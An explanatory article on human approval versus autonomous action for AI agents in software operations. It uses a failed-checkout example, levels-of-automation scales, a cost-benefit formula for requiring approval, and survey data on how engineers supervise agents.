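# Why engineers hesitate to let AI agents act on their own: trust, verification and the difference between recommending and acting

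## Background: what an agent does when it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions over several steps, such as running commands or changing settings. A large language model, which is a program trained on a lot of text to continue the text it receives, selects the actions. Software engineers use agents to find faults in programs, explain them and propose fixes, but many of these engineers don't allow the agent to carry out the fixes.

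Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a definition close to the one above, counting any AI system whose tools let it take actions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses a narrower definition, reserving the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. If a programmer has set the order of the steps and the model only carries them out, Anthropic calls the system a workflow. Under the narrower definition, nobody has written down beforehand what an agent will do, and this matters most for engineers' hesitation.

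### From writing text to running commands

A language model by itself produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, with a description of each and the form its inputs must take. One tool might search logs, and another might edit a file or restart a server. A tool call is a structured request from the model to use one of these tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never executes the operation. Other software does that and returns the result to the conversation.

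OpenAI's *function calling* guide uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The model returns a tool call for Paris. The application runs the weather code and sends back the output, and the model then answers that it is 25 degrees. An agent repeats this loop many times, and each result shapes the next request. If a search of the logs turns up an unfamiliar error, the next tool call may open the file that produced it.

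Ordinary software carries out every request an agent makes, so engineers can add a check before a request runs. The software can refuse certain commands outright or hold a command until a person approves it. Deciding whether to let an agent act means deciding which commands the software should run immediately, refuse or hold for approval.

Some tool calls only read information, while others change something, and the same model may have access to both kinds of tool. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes two systems at Google that differ in this way. AI Alert gathers evidence about a fault within about two minutes and has read-only access, so it cannot alter the service it is examining. AI Operator also investigates faults, but it can change the running service to repair them.

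A person who reads a recommended command may notice a mistake and not run it, but when an agent runs the command itself, the mistake takes effect immediately. The agent's next step then starts from the altered system. This is one way errors can compound, which Anthropic describes as a risk of autonomous agents in general. Running commands can also help the agent correct itself, because a failed test or an error message can show that the last step was wrong. A model that only writes text gets this feedback only if a person supplies it.

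### Developers and operations engineers

Most of the evidence about engineers and agents concerns people who work on software. They adopted agents early and use them heavily. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the almost one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems, though the sample covers only Anthropic's models.

A coding agent reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests, often on the developer's own machine. A bad command can delete files there, but a faulty edit normally has to get through review and release before it reaches a customer.

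Operations engineers are responsible for software in production, the live environment that customers use. At Google and many other companies, this job belongs to site reliability engineers, who also write software to automate the manual parts of it. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering describes an old conflict between developers, who want to launch new features, and operations engineers, who want nothing to break while they are responsible for the system. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so operations engineers had good reason to be wary of changes to production long before AI made any of them.

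Engineers take turns being on call, available at any hour to deal with a failure. Google's *Being On-Call* gives the typical time allowed for a response as five minutes for services that customers use directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. Such limits depend on how much downtime a service is allowed. One that promises to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for about 13 minutes a quarter.

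An incident is a failure, or a series of related failures and alerts, that engineers have to handle as one problem. Its root cause is the underlying fault that started it. Google says an incident takes six hours of work on average. That includes finding the root cause, repairing it, fixing related bugs and writing up what happened, so most of the time may go to work other than restoring the service.

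To find a root cause, engineers depend on observability, the practice of collecting measurements and logs from running software to understand its state. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes several kinds of data. Logs are timestamped messages from a program. Metrics are numbers summarised over time, such as the share of requests that fail. A trace records the path of one request through the services that handle it, so an engineer can see where a customer's order got stuck. Agents that diagnose faults work from the same data.

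When engineers suspect a recent change, they usually roll the software back to the previous version. Newson (2017), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, compares a rollback to an "undo" button, provided engineers understand the mechanism well and have tested it beforehand.

### A checkout that fails at 3 a.m.

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its software late at night. At 3 a.m. the checkout stops working. Customers can fill a basket but cannot pay, and an alert wakes the engineer on call.

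An agent is already investigating. It searches the logs and finds a burst of errors from the payment code. The metrics show that payments began to fail within minutes of the release, and the list of recent changes shows that the release altered that code. The agent concludes that the release is the root cause and that rolling it back would restore the checkout.

It could now recommend the rollback. The engineer would read the analysis, perhaps look at the logs, and run the command or decide against it. Or the agent could perform the rollback itself, and the checkout might be working again before the engineer had opened a laptop. The diagnosis is identical in both cases, and so is the command. (Researchers have described finer levels of automation between these two arrangements.)

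If the diagnosis is right, the shop loses sales with every minute of waiting. But the timing could be a coincidence. If the company that processes the shop's card payments changed something at the same hour, the rollback repairs nothing and sends the engineer looking in the wrong place. The rollback could also do damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to an older version may remove bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between.

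The engineer can also misjudge. Google warns that stress pushes people on call towards quick, habitual responses, such as assuming that the same alert, going off for the fourth time in a week, has the same cause as the last three times. A sleepy engineer who approves the agent's rollback may therefore add very little scrutiny.

Newson's account of a first incident at Google follows much the same course, except that people did all the work. A colleague noticed odd behaviour in a few virtual machines. The engineers traced it to one change in a release that was still going out, and rolled the release back. The damage stayed small because the release was gradual. Newson was formally in charge but kept asking a more experienced colleague whether plans sounded reasonable. So getting a second opinion before a consequential step was already part of operations work. With an agent, the difficulty is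 deciding when a second opinion is worth the delay.

### Fixed rules and agents

Operations engineers have spent decades handing actions in production over to machines, so their hesitation about letting AI agents act probably doesn't come from a dislike of automation.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, restarts programs that fail and replaces copies that disappear, without anyone approving each restart. A restart may get a program going again, but engineers still have to deal with any fault in the program itself.

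Kubernetes can also add copies of a program when demand rises. In the scheme set out in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the software checks the load every 15 seconds by default and applies a published formula:

copies needed = copies running × (current load ÷ target load), rounded up

An engineer could work out by hand what the software will do next. If four copies are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the formula multiplies four by 90/60, which gives six copies. The software does nothing if the ratio of actual to target use is within 10% of 1. Before removing copies, it takes the highest number the formula has given in the past five minutes. These settings stop it from adding and removing copies with every small fluctuation in demand.

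Google's advertising business used to keep its data in a set of databases, and when the main copy of one failed, an engineer had to switch the work to another copy. That took 30 to 90 minutes. After a move to shared machines made these switches a weekly event, each one had to take less than 30 seconds, which was impossible if the procedure waited for a human. In 2009 the team finished a program that met this limit 95% of the time. Google's engineers see no reason to make a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run" when the right response is already well defined.

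They add, however, that this kind of automation should stay within well-defined limits because it can make a bad situation worse. In one of their own examples, engineers had left the first disk in each machine of a large storage cluster unused to improve speed. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. It erased all the data in the cluster, but the data survived because Google had other live copies.

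Fixed rules can be unsafe too, but an engineer has written down each rule's condition and response in advance. Other engineers can read the rule, test it against past events and list everything it can do. When it goes wrong, they can find the faulty assumption and correct it everywhere the rule runs. An agent chooses its steps as it works. It may roll back a change one night, then change a setting or delete a file the next because the logs are slightly different. Engineers can restrict which tools it has, but they cannot look up in advance how it will use them.

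In the checkout example, a fixed rule could perform the same rollback. The shop's engineers might write a rule that restores the previous version if more than 5% of payments fail within fifteen minutes of a release. Google recommends automation that detects problems after a change and rolls it back, partly because people get tired and inattentive when they do repetitive work. An engineer could consistently welcome the 5% rule and still refuse to let an agent roll back the release. The engineer has approved only one narrow response to one measurable condition. Letting the agent act would also mean trusting how it interprets the evidence, including evidence that nobody foresaw.

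That wider scope is also why engineers want an agent. The rule is useless if payments fail an hour after the release, or on a night with no release. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where programmers cannot predict the number of steps or set a fixed path. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google's services have become too complex for fixed automation to handle fully. Engineers often use an agent to diagnose the problem and fixed software to check the repair before it runs.

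### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents already do this work on live systems. Google's AI Operator takes an alert, investigates several possible causes in parallel and selects a repair. An engineer must approve the repair for critical operations, but for minor incidents the agent carries it out alone, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents. They work at Google and give no overall success rate, and in one of their cases a wrong diagnosis left the fault in place. Even so, its unsupervised repairs at Google are strong evidence that agents can do operations work.

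Coding agents are now common among developers. In 2026, Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding agent use had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code. Users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Agents can also complete longer tasks than before. The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and models released since then have far exceeded that.

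Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that people give agents less latitude than the models can handle. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of the agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Such limits may reflect sensible caution or habits left over from weaker models.

When does an engineer have good reason to keep the final step for a person, and when does waiting for approval just prolong the failure? If a person must approve the step, will they catch the mistakes that approval is meant to stop?

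## The difference between recommending and acting

An agent recommends when it proposes a step and leaves a person to decide on it and carry it out. It acts when it carries out the step itself, whether or not anybody approved it first. In the checkout example, an agent that runs the rollback has acted, even if it waited for the engineer to press "approve".

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) define two points at which an engineer can give an AI more autonomy in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a study of how much autonomy developers at Microsoft accept. The AI crosses the action boundary when it moves from suggesting to producing the work or carrying out the step. It crosses the decision boundary when a person's sign-off becomes optional. Approval prompts, an agent's requests for permission to take one specific action, belong between the two because the agent does the work, but only after a person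 has agreed.

### Who decides and who acts

Who decides and who acts are separate questions. The answer to each can be a person or an agent, and all four combinations occur in operations work. People sometimes say that engineers want an agent's intelligence without its autonomy, but this suggests a single scale that runs from clever analysis to independent action.

The engineer at the shop might read the logs, choose the rollback and type the command, so that a person both decides and acts. Or the engineer might choose the rollback and tell the agent to perform it. The shop's 5% rule is similar, except that the engineers made their decision weeks earlier. In a third arrangement, the agent chooses the rollback and a half-awake engineer pastes in the command without reading it, so a person acts but the agent has in effect decided. In the fourth, the agent both chooses the rollback and performs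 it.

In an experiment on a control task, Endsley and Kaber separately varied who generated the options, who selected one and who implemented it (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999).

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day without supervision and still have almost no power to change anything.

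Google's read-only AI Alert investigates a fault without asking anyone which logs to search. Engineers who welcome such a system are already giving it autonomy, but they withhold permission to change the service.

### The scales

The best-known scale comes from work on undersea robots. In the 1970s no machine could do a whole job on the seabed by itself, so researchers looked for ways to let a computer do part of the job while an operator on the surface supervised. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation. The wording people usually quote comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and applies each level to the shop.

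| Level | What the computer does | The failed checkout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer finds and repairs the fault alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every repair it could find |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists a rollback and a restart |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent suggests the rollback, and the engineer runs it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent rolls back after the engineer presses "approve" |
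| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent rolls back in five minutes unless the engineer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent rolls back and sends the engineer a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The engineer learns of the rollback by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | The engineer hears of the rollback only if the agent rates it important |
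| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent rolls back, and the engineer has no say |

At levels 2 to 4, the machine only recommends. The action boundary lies between levels 4 and 5, and the decision boundary between 5 and 6. From level 7 upwards, the machine always decides and acts, and the levels differ mostly in how much the person is told. That matters in operations, because an engineer who doesn't know about a rollback will investigate a system that is no longer in the state they think it is. But how much the person is told is a separate question from who decides or who acts, and a single list from 1 to 10 hides the difference. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

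Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the shop, the agent might gather the logs and metrics and work out that the release caused the failure, all without help. It might then only suggest the rollback and leave the engineer to carry it out. A single number could not describe this common arrangement. Training slides from NASA reduce the four stages to two: working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it.

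A shorter scale makes the two boundaries easier to see. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used five levels, which Choudhuri and colleagues adapted for software work:

- **None:** the engineer repairs the checkout without AI.
- **Decision support:** the agent suggests the rollback, and the engineer decides and runs it.
- **Consensual:** the agent prepares and performs the rollback, which takes effect only after the engineer signs off.
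- **Monitored:** the agent decides and rolls back by default, and the engineer may veto.
- **Full automation:** the agent decides and rolls back on its own.

The action boundary comes after the second level and the decision boundary after the third. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred this scale to the four stages because it gives one level per task, so they could compare tasks as different as testing and mentoring. However, the scale doesn't record who did the diagnosis.

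Feng and colleagues wrote their scale for AI agents and named its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and the same model, tools and computer. The scale applies equally well to the shop. As an operator, the engineer runs the investigation and asks the agent to search a log now and then. As a collaborator, the engineer might check the card payment company while the agent reads the error messages, and can take over the agent's share at any time. When the engineer is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for advice, perhaps on whether the new release contained anything the shop can't do without. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or has reached a consequential step such as the rollback. An observer can only watch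 the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

The term "approver" can be misleading. An agent that asks permission for every command ranks low on this scale because it involves its user constantly, whereas an approver's agent makes most decisions alone and stops only for a few. The scale also has no obvious place for a veto on a single action, though both older scales do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale's five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. Developers may find the roles less natural. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted them for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 coding-agent users, but switched to a plain five-point scale because participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret.

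### What more automation does to the person

None of these scales shows which level is best. To find out, researchers have measured what happens to people as machines take over more of a task. Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of decision software, and then made the system fail. People who had kept less control were much less aware of the situation, probably because they had stopped working through the problem and were passively watching. Those who were less aware took longer to decide after the failure.

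The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation.

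The average was 0.51 for routine performance, when the automation worked. It was −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, so those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall, with an average of −0.29, though of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

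They then looked for where the harm began. Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose an action. In those experiments, the benefit in routine work was greater, at 0.68, and the harm after a breakdown was far greater, at −0.90. They suggest this is because people who have to choose the action themselves stay aware of what the system is doing.

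This boundary lies between the second and third stages, before the action boundary. An agent that tells the engineer "the release broke the payment code" is analysing. Once it adds "roll it back", it has begun to choose the action, even though it will not run anything. If the finding applies to agents, leaving only the final step to engineers does not protect their understanding of the system. To maintain it, they would also have to keep choosing repairs themselves, at least some of the time.

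It may not apply, though. The researchers found the boundary by searching through results they already had, only six experiments bear on it, and the participants were students in all but four of the 18. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of computer support. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and performed no worse after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one are a poor guide to the other.

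In reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a plant valve failed in the simulator, but the computer support never did. They also objected that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Even Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

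The objection about the valve seems to matter most for the shop. On-call engineers are much more like licensed crews than students, so the simulator study gives some reason for optimism about a night when the checkout breaks and the agent works. Engineers worry more about a night when the agent is wrong, which the study did not cover.

### When approval is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has proposed an action and the engineer can either let it go ahead or insist on approving it first. Five quantities matter:

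- *e*, the agent's error rate, meaning the share of such proposals that are wrong
- *h*, the chance that the reviewer catches an error
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes through
- *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time
- *D*, the cost of the delay

Without approval, the average loss from errors is e × L. With approval, only the errors that the reviewer misses get through, so the average loss falls to e × (1 − h) × L. The difference is what approval saves. The engineer pays for the review and the delay every time, including all the times when the agent was right. So approval is worth having if

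e × h × L > c + D

The following figures are illustrative. A wrong rollback costs the shop $200,000 because the old version mishandles orders placed since the release. The reviewer catches 80% of errors. A ten-minute review costs $5,000 in lost sales, at $500 a minute, plus $50 for the engineer's time.

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, approval saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $8,000 on average and costs $5,050. The agent should recommend the rollback, or hold it until the engineer approves. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, approval saves $1,600 and still costs $5,050, so the agent should act. The break-even point is where the two sides are equal:

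e = (c + D) ÷ (h × L) = $5,050 ÷ $160,000 ≈ 3.2%

The action and the engineer are the same in both cases, but a fall of four percentage points in the error rate is enough to make a sensible habit of caution wasteful.

The other quantities can matter just as much. If the engineer is exhausted and catches only 20% of errors, approval saves $2,000 at the 5% error rate and no longer pays. The 80% catch rate is a guess, and real rates have to be measured. If the agent proposes an equally risky change on a quiet afternoon, when nobody is losing sales, the delay costs nothing and the review costs $50, so approval is worthwhile for any agent that errs more than about three times in 10,000. An engineer could reasonably let an agent act in an emergency and make the same agent ask permission the next day. The possible loss also varies from one command to the next, which is a reason to grant permission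 for kinds of action rather than for an agent as a whole.

So far the reviewer has made only one kind of mistake, missing an error. Reviewers also reject actions that were right. Feng and colleagues note that a user's involvement can make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to follow, and an unfamiliar fault at 3 a.m. may well be. Let *f* be the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct action, and *W* the cost of doing so. Approval is then worth having if

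e × h × L > c + D + (1 − e) × f × W

Suppose the engineer rejects one correct rollback in ten, and each rejection keeps the checkout broken for another hour, at a cost of $30,000. At the 5% error rate, this adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $30,000 = $2,850 to the cost of approval. Approval now costs $7,900 and saves $8,000, a net gain of only $100. The break-even error rate rises from 3.2% to about 4.9%.

In practice the engineer rarely knows the error rate, *e*, but that alone does not justify requiring approval. The saving from approval grows in proportion to *e*, so an engineer who thinks 1% and 5% equally likely can use the average, 3%. In the version without wrongful rejections, approval then saves $4,800 and costs $5,050, so the agent should act without approval, though the margin is small. But reviewing the agent's early proposals also shows the engineer how often it is wrong. The formula leaves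 out the value of that information, which favours requiring approval at the start.

The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. If reviewers catch the obvious mistakes but miss the subtle, more damaging ones, requiring approval prevents less damage than the formula suggests.

### Cases near the boundaries

Some engineers accept every recommendation they receive. The agent is still only recommending on all the scales above, but if the engineer would accept a wrong proposal as readily as a right one, *h* is zero. The review then delays the work, and its only benefit is that there is a person to hold responsible. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about risk: if an agent can do something dangerous after one easy approval, it is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval. However, an engineer who has accepted every recommendation may still be checking them, since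 the agent may have been right each time. We can only tell by looking at cases in which the agent was wrong.

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which other developers can review before it becomes part of the program. An agent that writes one seems best described as acting on a copy of the code and recommending a change to the product. It has acted by the definition of the action boundary, since it has produced the work. But the change has not yet affected the shop's customers, and a person still decides whether it will.

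While writing the change, the agent may also have run commands, installed software or read files containing passwords. Wu and colleagues stress that such effects may never appear in the code that the developer reviews, so approving the agent's actions is a separate check from reviewing its code. Among developers in their survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely.

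An agent that acts unless someone vetoes it looks much like one that asks for approval, since both announce the rollback and give the engineer a chance to stop it. But if nobody answers, only the first goes ahead, which puts them on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The value of a veto depends on whether anyone is watching, so it makes more sense in a staffed control room than when the engineer may be asleep. With the figures above, a five-minute window costs $2,500 in sales. If there is an even chance that the engineer sees the message in time, the overall chance of catching an error drops to 40%, and at the 5% error rate the veto saves $4,000. If the engineer is asleep, the veto saves nothing and the failure lasts five minutes longer.

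Requiring approval also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true for a pull request, because the product keeps working while the change waits. At the shop, each minute of waiting loses money. If the checkout lost $5,000 a minute instead of $500, a ten-minute review would cost about $50,000, and the break-even error rate would rise to 31%. It would then be better to let an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time roll back at once than to make it wait, provided that a wrong rollback still costs no more than $200,000.

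An approval prompt appears only when the agent proposes something. If the agent wrongly decides that a burst of payment errors is harmless and closes the alert, the engineer has nothing to reject. Only a separate alarm, or a person looking at the system for some other reason, would catch the mistake.

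## What surveys of engineers report

Few engineers can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes or how likely they are to catch them. But thousands have answered surveys about how they use AI and how much they trust it, and their answers seem to conflict. In some surveys most respondents supervise their agents, but in another most companies with agents let them make some changes without review or are preparing to.

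### Operations engineers on analysis and action

Grafana Labs sells observability software, so it has easy access to the people who keep live systems running. For Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey*, the company collected 1,363 responses from engineers and technology leaders in 76 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. It recruited them through its website, newsletters and social media, and at industry events. One question was how valuable it would be if AI in their observability platform could do each of six things. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) gives the share who saw value in each:

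| What the AI would do | Share who see value |
|---|---|
| Generate dashboards, alerts or queries | 92% |
| Surface problems before they cause downtime | 92% |
| Forecast and spot trends | 91% |
| Help to find root causes | 91% |
| Help new users understand the system | 89% |
| Take autonomous actions, such as automatic repairs | 77% |

Distrust was also highest for autonomous action, at 15%, compared with 4% to 5% for the other uses. Another 8% saw no value in autonomous action, according to Grafana Labs' press release (2026).

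The respondents distinguished between AI analysis and AI action, but about three quarters still welcomed action. Grafana's article discusses the difference under the heading "The trust gap", although only 15% of respondents expressed distrust.

The 77% who saw value in autonomous action include people who chose "somewhat valuable". Only 49% called it very valuable or critical, compared with 75% for surfacing problems early. The gap between the two uses is 26 percentage points on this stricter measure, and 15 points when "somewhat valuable" is included.

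The shares for value, distrust and no value add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick one. An engineer might well think automatic repairs would be very valuable but not trust today's AI to make them. That engineer could report only one view, so the 15% may understate distrust. The question was also hypothetical, and it covered both automatic repairs and "triggering workflows", which could mean something as harmless as opening a ticket.

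Respondents at smaller firms were warier of autonomous action. At companies with 100 or fewer employees, 35% either distrusted it or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. Grafana found this surprising, since people often expect AI to help small firms compete with large ones. A speculative explanation is that large firms have more tests, spare capacity and staff to contain a bad repair.

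Grafana also asked what would be most likely to stop people from using AI for critical tasks. The most common answer, at 26%, was having to supply too much context by hand, and Grafana concluded that the biggest obstacle is "friction" rather than fear. Supplying context was also the top answer (32%) among those who called autonomous action critical to their work, but those who saw no value in it most often said that AI breaks too much or fails to adapt (31%).

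The two complaints may overlap more than Grafana suggests. In the checkout example, an agent without information about a change at the card payment company may attribute the problem to the release and roll it back. An engineer who complains about supplying context could be objecting to typing it or to the mistakes the agent makes without it.

Ninety-five percent of respondents said it was important for AI to show its reasoning, including its sources, its queries and how confident it is, though this again includes those who answered "somewhat important". Grafana's two accounts of the sceptics seem to conflict. Sceptics are the most likely to call shown reasoning critical in the article, but people who see no value in AI are the least likely to think it important in the full report. Both could be true if the article's sceptics distrust AI and the report's have no use for it. In that case, those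 who distrust AI might be persuaded, provided that the reasoning an agent shows really helps them check its work.

All these answers are nearly a year old or older. Grafana warned in March 2026 that models had improved dramatically since it began collecting responses.

### Developers use agents more and still supervise them

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals for *Agents on a leash*. Of these, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely without supervision, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved system changes.

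The rise in use is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Stack Overflow recruited people for the April survey through an open call on its blog, *Human input needed: take our survey on AI agents* (2026), which attracts people with something to say about agents. The share who used no AI at all also rose from 14% to 21% between the two surveys. It seems unlikely that that many developers gave up AI in a year when agents spread quickly, so the two groups of respondents probably differed.

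The call also included a question about whether readers were "still" approving an agent's steps or had "moved to" overseeing it, as if step-by-step approval were a stage that people leave behind. A few lines later, it included a joke about agents that rewrite an entire program uninvited. It is hard to say whether the question's wording or the joke would have influenced the answers more.

Worries about agents declined as use grew. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%. Most people still supervised their agents, so people can become more confident in an agent's work without letting it work alone.

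The company's much larger annual survey asked about trust directly. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
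| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow compares the 87% of respondents who expressed some trust in AI with 31% in 2025. The answer options changed, and the new total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether trust has grown. The separate answers are more useful. Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depended on whether they could easily check the output, and only about one in fifteen trusted AI with important decisions.

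Developers also use AI much less once their code is running. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Reluctance to let agents act is probably not the only reason for the low figure. Many developers never operate a live system. Troubleshooting is also mostly analysis, which nine in ten of Grafana's respondents would welcome from an AI, so its inclusion should have kept the figure higher if reluctance were the only reason.

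None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part.

Research by DORA, Google Cloud's programme on software teams, is less helpful on this question. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025, and *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) described AI as a nearly universal part of their work. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises the main message of DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI, which is that AI magnifies the problems of companies with weak engineering practices. A company could take that as a reason for stricter review, but it doesn't show how many engineers let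 agents act.

### Surveys that find autonomy already common

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 engineers, founders, product managers and others who work with AI. Among those building with agents, the share whose agents had write access, meaning permission to change data as well as read it, rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Agent use among all respondents reached 95%, which Barr Yaron, an investor, said seemed high. These results seem hard to reconcile with the 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents who rarely or never let agents run alone.

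VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked companies about production changes that no person reviews. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents either allowed some of these changes based on automated tests or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) also reports that the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

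The 56% includes 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still building towards it. Among all 140 respondents, including those whose companies have no autonomous agents, 27% allowed such changes and 35% ruled them out.

Some of the 19-point fall between July and August could be noise. The respondents in the two months were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. The August figure comes from about 118 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. However, Plumb reports that the rise in companies keeping human review was statistically significant.

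In the past year, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Plumb doesn't claim that these failures caused the shift, but they would give a company good reason to keep using automated tests while refusing to release AI on the basis of those tests alone.

### Why the results differ

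Part of the explanation is who answered. Plumb gives separate figures for VentureBeat respondents with the final say on buying AI, which allows a rough comparison. In July, 88% of these buyers said their companies allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If buyers were as common among respondents at companies with agents as in the whole sample, the figure for everyone else was about 65%. In August, the buyers' figure was 61%, and the same calculation gives about 50% for the rest. Buyers seem more likely than other respondents to report autonomy, perhaps because they know about plans that others don't or are less likely to deal with the failures.

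The change in the share of buyers does not explain the fall between July and August. Buyers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, and since they reported more autonomy, their larger share should have pushed the August figure up.

Grafana's results show a similar difference between roles. Directors of engineering were the most likely to name AI as an important criterion when choosing observability tools, at 27%, and members of platform teams, who run the shared systems that other engineers build on, were the least likely, at 10%. The difference isn't only between managers and engineers, though. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 52% of software architects used agents daily, compared with 50% of senior executives and 40% of developers.

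Survey results also depend on whether the sample includes companies that have not adopted agents. Excluding companies without autonomous agents raises VentureBeat's figure for unreviewed changes already in place from 27% to 32%. Yaron's 89% covers only people who build with agents, and they had presumably decided that an agent was worth having.

Wording probably explains even more, because the same shop could give accurate answers to all three surveys that seem to conflict. Suppose the online shop lets an agent correct spelling mistakes on its help pages without review, as long as the automated tests pass. The agent can also roll back the checkout, but only after an engineer approves it. The shop would count as allowing unreviewed production changes in VentureBeat's survey because of the help pages, and its agent would count as having write access in Yaron's. The shop's on-call engineer could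 truthfully tell Stack Overflow that the agent rarely runs unsupervised and that the team blocks unapproved system changes.

An agent with write access can make changes, but a person may still have to approve them. Yaron found that the two leading controls on agents were human approval and limits on which actions are available to them. The rise from 52% to 89% shows that builders have become far more willing to let agents do the work, though they may still be checking it.

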